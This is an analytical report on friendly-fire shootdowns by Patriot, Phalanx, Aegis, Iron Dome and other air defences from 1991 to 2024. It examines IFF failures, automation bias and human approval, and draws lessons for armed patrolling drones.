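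In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls Patriot's manual mode "semi-automatic" and traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers designed it for nuclear war, in which commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and more ambiguous radar tracks.

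Early studies by Hawley and colleagues suggested that Patriot's software was too "brittle" to run automatically against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual situations badly. When the system entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each shot. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles then made the Army complacent.

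In 2003 Patriot's job was again to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Both crews that destroyed a friendly jet thought they were firing at a missile, so they had little reason to check whether the target was a friendly aircraft.

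Some crews already had reason to doubt the symbols. Before the invasion, Riggs saw false missile tracks appear on Patriot screens in Kuwait. Some matched no real object, and others were caused by friendly aircraft. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes the system, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the news crew that they had nearly destroyed a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an Army briefing that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

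### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. The fullest public official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

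The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol that showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The board found that they had followed their rules for self-defence.

The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army knew which enemy it was fighting, so it could have narrowed the criteria with little loss.

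The missing IFF reply also counted twice. The software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew's query went unanswered, they learned little new, because a real missile would not have replied either.

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the power supply had probably failed, and that the cockpit equipment may not have warned the crew. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

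Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this made the accident more likely. The missing codes may have mattered less than the board thought, because a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

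The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as urging "every effort" to "avoid autonomous fire units", and presents this as advice against automatic mode, but the Army may have been warning mainly about isolated batteries.

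The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited for its flight path to change. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, such as when the radar first tracked the jet and when the missile symbol appeared. Ten seconds would have left the crew time to do almost nothing except trust or reject the label. They could have tried to check it if they had a minute, though McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, doubts that the slow radio relay could have produced an answer in time.

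Patriot instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. Waiting would also have been a risk for soldiers who believed that a missile was about to hit them.

Early reports blamed the dead airmen. According to Riggs, news stories said that they had failed to switch on their IFF. Government Executive reported that the jet had missed a zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The board concluded that the navigator had not turned the IFF off, and that the jet had followed the published return procedures for speed and height. Those procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

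### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile damaged the radar, but Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, reported no casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and it had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the screens to question the identification. The Patriot never fired, and it isn't clear that it was about to. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the radar lock as preparation for a launch. It quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, who thought the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an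 Iraqi one and "did the right thing".

IFF was little help to the pilot, because it helps a battery identify an aircraft but gives the aircraft no way to identify a battery's radar. Other aircrews in the same position called the crew of a radar plane and asked them to get the battery to break its lock. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who says they made these calls while manoeuvring hard and dropping chaff, which confuses radar. A pilot who expected a missile within seconds might not have risked waiting for an answer.

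Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of software running without people, but a person fired the only shot. An automated weapon can therefore cause friendly fire without firing, if its behaviour makes someone else think it is about to attack. The armed drone patrolling near the front could provoke a similar response by turning towards an armed drone from the neighbouring brigade.

### The F/A-18

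After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This protected friendly aircraft only if everyone understood that, with the system still in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready could cause it to fire.

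Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's control centre, which also classified the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The control centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

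Sources who spoke to Riggs said that the symbol looked more credible than any earlier false track. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery, and it indicated that several batteries were tracking the object. The crew could have opened the tab that gave the object's speed, but no one did before the missiles launched. Riggs had left the battery by then, and the sources are unnamed, but most of their account fits Central Command's.

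The agreement among the two batteries and the control centre was weaker evidence than their operators thought, because all three used the same kind of equipment and were passing their conclusions to one another. Two patrolling drones with the same recognition software could likewise confirm each other's mistakes.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the control centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Central Command's summary describes a deliberate order to launch, but Riggs's sources, like Hawley, describe an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automated launch.

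If Hawley is right, this was supervised autonomy rather than human approval, because the software chose the target and fired after an officer had unknowingly removed the last safeguard. A drone operator could make the same mistake by arming a patrolling drone's weapon as a precaution while the drone is set to fire by itself.

Hawley also says that the original track was a false ballistic missile created by radar interference, with no real missile or aircraft behind it. The Patriot interceptor used its own seeker to look for that missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system had classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, and Hawley had said the same in 2007.

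The difference affects which safeguards could have worked. If the software had mislabelled a real jet, a valid IFF reply or the jet's speed might have exposed the error. If the track was false, an IFF query could have gone to empty sky, and the track's speed might have looked right for a missile. Investigators had little data to check which had happened because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

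According to the same sources, other officers avoided similar mistakes. At a battery about 100 miles further south, the second F/A-18 changed on the screen from an unknown aircraft into a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they checked the flight data and held their fire. The day after White's death, the battery that had fired on his jet showed 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. Its officers had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system enough to do so. People can evidently stop such mistakes when they have time to check or a reason to doubt the system.

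### The Defense Science Board's remedy

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on complex chains of failures. It said there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

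IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The Army briefing quoted by Government Executive gives one cause: in earlier tests, so many radars sent queries that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. The briefing recommended relying more on procedural identification.

Air-defence units also lacked a shared picture of the sky, because Patriot batteries, Aegis warships and radar planes often could not exchange tracks or tell which tracks referred to the same aircraft. The Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". Coyle had reported related problems in 1995, when the services used different message formats and methods of matching tracks.

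The third shortfall was the operating method. Patriot ran largely automatically, and crews learned to trust its software. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with nine missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly sorties. According to the Army briefing, Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had become worse at keeping track of the aircraft around them.

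To fix the operating method, the Board called for giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley quotes unclassified extracts from the Board's full report that recommend a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". The Board also wanted IFF properly fixed, better links between air defences, and safe return corridors for aircraft.

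Greater operator control might well have saved White. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready would not have fired a missile without someone's approval. Greater control would probably have done less for the Tornado, because the British board found that the Patriot crew already controlled the decision to fire but lacked the information to make it well. A data link or narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would have helped that crew more than another approval step.

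### Who was to blame

Central Command and the British board emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. Central Command said that the jet's IFF had failed, leading the Patriot system to misidentify it, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the IFF had failed but listed this as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned Patriot: its missile criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

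Opinions also differed about the F/A-18 shootdown. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the attack after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight and doubted that the launch crew knew they had fired at a jet. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, Central Command's investigation found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but the investigation's summary did not specify how. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

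Hawley became involved in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked how the branch had reached a point where such accidents could happen. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigators' files, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

They traced the failures back years. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem, and trainers had not taught crews about it. Automation had turned operators into supervisors, yet their training still consisted largely of routine drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

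Hawley had warned about most of this in a 1992 paper, and after the war a senior member of the Army's investigating team said that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley therefore had a stake in this explanation. But the investigators also criticised the Army's reliance on drills, and the Defense Science Board and the British board both described crews who had learned to trust the system.

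In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy set out to explain the Tornado's loss without blaming anyone. The thesis uses a method by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. This method treats safety as a set of limits that each level of an organisation must enforce on the level below. For each level, the analyst asks which limit failed, what people there knew, and why their actions made sense to them at the time.

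Applying the method to the Tornado shooting, McCarthy finds failures well beyond the Patriot crew. Battalion headquarters let the battery operate without a data link or Mode 1 codes because troops nearby needed protection from missiles. It did not radio tighter missile criteria to the crew, who could have entered them by hand. The RAF wing checked only one IFF mode on the ground. Air commanders approved a route without accounting for the Patriot batteries, even though liaison officers linked the air and land headquarters. McCarthy also asks why nobody noticed during the mission that the Tornado was not answering IFF queries. The thesis relies mainly on the published British and American summaries, so its explanations for what happened inside the headquarters are partly guesswork.

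McCarthy and Hawley both trace the errors to the organisations behind the crews, but they disagree about what operators can do. McCarthy recommends training crews to classify targets independently and override the software when it is wrong. By 2017 Hawley thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, a view Bode and Watts later shared. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. Hawley would keep automation, which may be necessary against a mass missile attack, but wants crews to learn from experience when to trust it.

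### What changed, and what came back

The quickest change after White's death was to require Air Force permission before Patriot could fire, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

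The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists more permanent improvements. Battalion control centres received satellite radios to connect them with the headquarters that identified aircraft and authorised shots, and engineers changed the software to classify objects and match tracks better. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out these and the board's other recommendations.

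The Army next tested a larger software upgrade and a new fire coordination centre at battalion level. It had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough, so the centre was meant to give a larger team more complete information before anyone fired. Hawley's team, which helped evaluate the test in 2006, found that simulated friendly-fire shootings were still far too common, as were the conditions that cause them, such as lost tracks and broken network links.

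The crews in that test had not reached the expected standard in training. Hawley warned that this undermined the results, which therefore cannot show how much of the problem lay in the software. The new equipment did not, however, make up for the crews' poor preparation. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the upgraded system than the existing standard provided. The request to release the software still took little account of these problems.

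By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions, and taught crews to question the system's labels, using cases like those of 2003. But according to Hawley, it had not made training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

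The loss of three American F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 may not belong in Patriot's record. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, and recalled the shootings of 2003. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. If they were right, a crewed aircraft shot down the three jets, and the incident provides no evidence about whether Patriot's old faults had returned.

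## Automatic guns and missiles on warships

When the US Army told Patriot crews in 1984 not to use automatic mode, the US Navy had already spent about four years fitting ships with a gun that could fire by itself. Navies had a stronger case for automatic fire because a ship has only seconds to stop an anti-ship missile that gets past its other defences, and few friendly aircraft have any reason to fly straight at a warship.

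### Phalanx and Aegis

The gun, called Phalanx, is a 20-millimetre rotary cannon on a mount with its own radars and computer. One radar searches for approaching objects and another tracks the target the computer has chosen. The computer then aims and fires the gun, and corrects its aim by tracking the bullets. In automatic mode it does all this without an order for each shot. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that the gun could open fire two seconds after detecting a target.

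An Iraqi Silkworm missile that threatened an American battleship in 1991 flew at 605 knots, or about 311 metres a second. At that speed, a missile covers the last 1,500 metres, roughly the gun's effective range, in about five seconds.

Phalanx has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Its computer judges a target by whether it is approaching, how fast, and whether it could hit the ship. It therefore treats anything that moves enough like an incoming missile as an enemy. The crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's way or switch off automatic fire.

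Switching off an automatic gun is also dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew had put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby about a minute before the first missile hit. The gun never fired, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

Aegis is a much larger system that connects a ship's main radar, IFF equipment, data links and long-range missiles. Its crew can choose how much to automate. At the most manual setting, an operator picks each target and orders each shot. At intermediate settings, the software prepares an attack, which a person must approve. At the most automatic setting, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the captain has set, such as speed, height and distance, unless someone stops it.

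Aegis usually has more time and more information than Phalanx. A missile flying at the Silkworm's speed takes more than two and a half minutes to cover 50 kilometres, although one flying just above the waves may stay below the radar's horizon until it is much closer.

### The Jarrett's gun and the Missouri's chaff

Before dawn on 25 February 1991, Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles at American and British ships off Kuwait. One crashed into the sea, and the other headed for the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that gives a missile's radar a false target.

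The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in "automatic target-acquisition mode", according to the encyclopedia article *USS Jarrett*. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

The chaff fooled a friendly gun much as it was meant to fool an enemy missile. A chaff cloud soon slows down and drifts with the wind, so a speed test should have excluded it. The article does not explain why the gun fired anyway, and its phrase for the gun's mode does not make it entirely clear whether an operator had any part in firing the burst. The official summary, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, credits the decoys and the Gloucester but does not mention the Jarrett. The published evidence for this incident is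 thinner than for the other three.

If the article is right, the case shows a weakness in Canning's proposal to let machines attack only other machines. The chaff carried no people, but a crewed battleship was close to it, and rounds that miss or pass through a target keep going. A patrolling drone with a gun would pose the same danger to anyone beyond the reconnaissance drone it fired at. An interceptor that rams its target mostly avoids this problem, though falling wreckage could still hit people.

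### The Yugiri and the towing aircraft

In June 1996 an American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack jet, was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii. The ship's crew were supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire live ammunition at the target. Instead the ship's Phalanx gun, firing 50 rounds a second, hit the jet, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The engines caught fire and the hydraulics failed. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

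The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres a second. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind it, while a Japanese defence official put the distance at 100 metres. If the American figure is right, the target was about 23 seconds behind the jet, which left plenty of time to let the jet pass before enabling the gun. If the Japanese figure is right, the gap was just over half a second, and the exercise was reckless from the start. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, compiled from unofficial sources, gives a longer distance than the Americans did, 5.5 to 6 kilometres.

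Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault. They told reporters that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane. TWZ reports that the cause later turned out to be human error, but does not specify what the error was. Enabling the gun too early would explain what happened, because the jet was the first large object to approach the ship and the target was only about two metres long.

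Human error only partly describes the Yugiri accident. The weather was clear, no enemy was present, and the crew knew the jet was American. Nobody decided to shoot at it, but the crew's knowledge could not protect the jet unless someone programmed it into the gun or held the gun's fire. The armed drone patrolling near the front could fail in the same way if its operator knew about the neighbouring brigade's flight but did not enter it in the drone's software.

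Manufacturers have since added infrared and optical cameras that point where the gun points, so an operator can look at the target before firing. Such a check would probably have saved the Intruder, but it is less useful when a missile is five seconds away.

### The Hessen and the silent Reaper

The German frigate Hessen reached the Red Sea in late February 2024 to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was attacking them with drones and missiles. Within days, the Hessen fired two SM-2 long-range missiles at an unidentified drone, which was an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large reconnaissance drone that can also carry weapons. Both missiles missed. Accounts give different dates for the incident, from 24 to 27 February.

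The Hessen's radar had detected the drone, but the crew received no IFF signal. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German military news site's report that the Reaper was flying with its transponder off. Der Spiegel suggested that it might have been on a separate American counter-terrorism mission, according to *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (DW, 2024). If so, the Americans working with the Europeans to protect shipping may not have known about the flight either.

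The crew tried to identify the drone first. A defence ministry spokesman said that they had asked partners or allies in the area, according to B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024). According to an official briefing to the German parliament, quoted in marineforum's *Hesse" on fire*, the Hessen followed the call procedure for identification without success, then informed allied ships and aircraft about the drone and began to defend itself under its rules of engagement.

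How the allies replied is less clear. marineforum, a German naval magazine, says that queries to both the American-led and the European operations produced no result. The spokesman said that communication with other allied operators "didn't work", according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*. But DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) describes the crew as having received "no or a negative response". The difference matters because a reply from the right headquarters that the drone was not American would have been real evidence that it was hostile, while silence meant only that the question had not reached anyone who knew the answer and was willing to give it.

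The commander ordered the shot. About 15 merchant ships were nearby, so waiting could have put other crews at risk. Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, head of the German navy, said the crew had followed the manual's procedure and that he would have done the same. But according to marineforum, the drone was flying past the ship, not towards it, at less than 500 kilometres an hour. That course and speed make an imminent attack on the Hessen less likely, though the drone might have been heading for a merchant ship or finding targets for someone else.

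According to the parliamentary briefing, the missiles missed because of a technical error in one of the frigate's radar systems, which the crew soon fixed. marineforum adds that a missile has more trouble hitting an aircraft that crosses at long range, as the Reaper did, than one flying straight at the ship. The Reaper flew on undamaged, but since it survived because of an equipment failure, the miss is no evidence that the safeguards worked. B2 points out that the same fault could have been disastrous if the drone had been hostile.

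This incident is the closest of the four to the patrolling drone's problem. The target was an uncrewed reconnaissance drone that did not respond to IFF, and a person had time to ask about it. Bode and Watts want operators to be able to check what the software shows against a separate source. The Hessen's crew tried to do this, but the source had no answer, so they still fired on a friendly drone. A human check would have been much more useful if the allies had agreed beforehand who would answer and whether silence meant "hold fire" or "not ours".

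### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Ten months later, in the same sea, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two crewed friendly jets. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, directed air and missile defence for the group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with cruise missiles and drones sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

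*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reconstructs the night from the investigation. Most of the carrier's aircraft had landed by about 10 p.m. GMT. A radar plane, some tankers and two defensive patrols were still flying, but observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft were back. At 11.23 p.m. the cruiser detected two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to land on the carrier. The ship's system tagged them as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

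About a minute later the Gettysburg's crew announced by radio that they were engaging, and fired an SM-2 missile in what the captain believed was self-defence. The first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The two aviators on board saw the launch and assumed that the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, just before it hit the jet. Rescuers recovered both aviators.

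About 40 seconds after the first launch, the cruiser fired at the second jet, five nautical miles behind. Its crew, who had seen the explosion, sent a mayday call and accelerated. They considered ejecting, but the pilot decided to wait a moment. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. They landed safely. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

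The captain would have had good reason to doubt the picture if he had known how often his equipment was failing. In the previous week the crew had logged an average of 11 failures a day in Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF. The system had five more failures and resets in the five hours before the shooting, and nobody reported them to the strike group. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty did not know the system was not working.

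The Tornado's transponder was probably at fault in 2003, but on the Gettysburg the fault was in the ship's interrogator, the equipment that queries transponders. The investigation describes stale IFF displays, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that the system failed to match with tracks. A friendly aircraft with a working transponder can therefore appear not to reply if the ship cannot process its signal. A shooter has to test its own interrogator before it treats a missing reply as suspicious, for example by checking that it can still identify a known friendly aircraft.

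Link 16, the radio network that American ships and aircraft use to share tracks and report their own positions, had also been unreliable on the Gettysburg for weeks. It went down at about 6 p.m. that night and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shooting, but the ship still had trouble with the position reports that aircraft send over it. The radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar. The Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing, so the crew had little time to watch the two tracks.

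A third system, Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says that the system was down and that a working one would have removed any chance of friendly fire. The second claim is too strong, because the investigation lists a failure to match IFF replies with that system's tracks among the ship's recurring faults. With better radar data, the crew might have seen two aircraft tracked more accurately but still marked "unknown".

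None of the published findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. Investigators treated both launches as the captain's decision, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports that investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is automation bias, though they did not use that term.

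The strike group could overrule him because it used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This is close to supervised autonomy, with a ship's captain in place of the software. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The supervisors failed to use their veto in time even though they could consult the carrier's own traffic and call a person. An operator watching an interceptor drone may have less traffic information and be less able to reach a person.

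The investigators concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The approach controllers were already talking to one of the jets, so it is easy to accept that the group had the information. It is more debatable whether the Gettysburg's crew had enough time before the first launch, which came about a minute after detection and followed hours of defending against real missiles. A better plan would have given them more time than quicker thinking would have. The crew had only a few printed slides from the strike briefing, and the slides left out the plan for the defensive patrols and the zones in which ships and fighters would share the work.

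U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up when a superior is about to make a mistake. This short summary doesn't mention the equipment, but according to TWZ, Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. The captain may have made a bad decision, but a captain on another ship could have faced the same IFF problem.

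### Wrong object or wrong identification

The table applies the three questions about software, approval and identification to each incident.

| Incident | What the software did | Who decided to fire | Where identification failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett, 1991 | Selected a chaff cloud and apparently fired at it | Nobody chose the chaff; the crew had put the gun in an automatic mode | The gun treated chaff as a missile |
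| Yugiri, 1996 | Locked on to the jet instead of the towed target | The crew meant to fire at the target | The crew knew the jet was friendly, but the gun could not tell |
| Hessen, 2024 | Tracked a drone that gave no IFF reply | The ship's commander | The drone's transponder was off, and allies did not identify it |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Showed two returning jets as unknown | The ship's captain | The ship's IFF was faulty, and the crew thought friendly aircraft had landed |

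On the Jarrett and the Yugiri, the automated system targeted the wrong object, although the Yugiri's crew probably made the error possible. Critics of automation can fairly cite these two incidents. On the Hessen and the Gettysburg, people fired at the object they meant to hit but were wrong about whose it was. Those incidents are evidence against relying on a person's approval, at least when that person has no better information than the equipment provides.

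Phalanx is a last-second gun built to fire without waiting, whereas crews normally order long-range missile launches themselves, so each kind of weapon tends to produce its own kind of error. The errors are therefore not evidence that the machines improved between the 1990s and 2024 while the people got worse. It is also not clear that automatic fire would have spared the two later targets. A program set to attack anything silent would have fired at the Reaper too. One that required a target to be approaching fast might have spared both the Reaper and the first Super Hornet, which was flying at half the speed of the Silkworm in 1991, but it would also have let a slow attack drone through.

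In three of the four cases, somebody already knew the target was friendly: the Yugiri's own crew, the Reaper's operators and the Truman's approach controllers. If the drone patrolling near the front targeted a neighbouring brigade's quadcopter, the person who knew would be the quadcopter's pilot. An approval button lets the armed drone's own operator decide whether to attack, but that operator may have no connection to the brigade.

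## Friendly drones shot down by their own side

In May 2021, during 11 days of fighting with Hamas in Gaza, an Israeli Iron Dome battery shot down an Israeli Skylark reconnaissance drone. Iron Dome fires missiles mainly at incoming rockets, and it had only just begun to intercept drones in combat, which the air force considered a significant achievement, according to The Jewish Press (2021). An artillery unit called the Sky Riders uses Skylarks to gather intelligence for ground troops. The lightest version weighs seven kilograms, flies for up to three hours and is very quiet, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021).

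The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirmed the hit and said it was investigating. UAS Vision's *Iron Dome Shot Down an Israeli Drone* (2021), a reproduction of a Haaretz newspaper report, says the soldiers operating the battery mistook the drone for a hostile aircraft. The War Zone considered the cause unclear, partly because Iron Dome is heavily automated. On at least one earlier occasion, the system had mistaken machine-gun fire for rockets and launched a large group of interceptors. Both accounts would fit if the software mislabeled the drone and the soldiers trusted the label, so the case is weak evidence that either the crew or the system was at fault.

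In the same conflict, an Iron Dome battery misidentified an Israeli F-15 fighter as a target and fired at it. The ground crew noticed the error seconds before impact and made the missile self-destruct, according to Shoval (2021). A Skylark is less likely to be saved this way, since it has no pilot aboard to call for help and probably no transponder.

Iron Dome batteries have also fired at other Israeli drones. One shot near the Lebanese border set off rocket sirens and apparently missed, according to The New Arab's *Sirens blare as Israel mistakenly shoots at own drone near Lebanon border*. During later fighting with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, senior officers said that batteries had misidentified and shot down several Sky Rider drones, according to Calcalist's *Iron Dome’s new nemesis*. Batteries had also killed migrating cranes, because a flock's height, speed and weak radar echo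 can resemble a drone's. One officer said that "when there is doubt, we launch". Software that followed this human policy of presuming unknown objects hostile would also fire on cranes.

### What the 40 per cent figure counts

In May 2024, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, a US Marine officer who worked on command and control for Marine aviation, told an exhibition audience that 40 per cent of the drones Israel knocked out were its own, according to Trevithick (2024), in *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones*.

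Pruden did not say what period or place the figure covered, though he implied that it came from recent operations, especially in Gaza. He also did not say which weapons were responsible, and "knocked out" could include rifle fire, missiles and jamming. The figure came from an American describing an ally's experience, and the IDF had not released totals to check it against.

Pruden also did not say how many of the shots involved automation. He attributed the friendly fire to troops on the front line who see a small drone, cannot identify it at once and shoot because it might attack within seconds. These are hurried human decisions, so the figure is poor evidence about autonomous weapons. It is also a share of the drones that Israel hit, so it depends on how many enemy drones were flying and does not measure the chance that any one identification was wrong.

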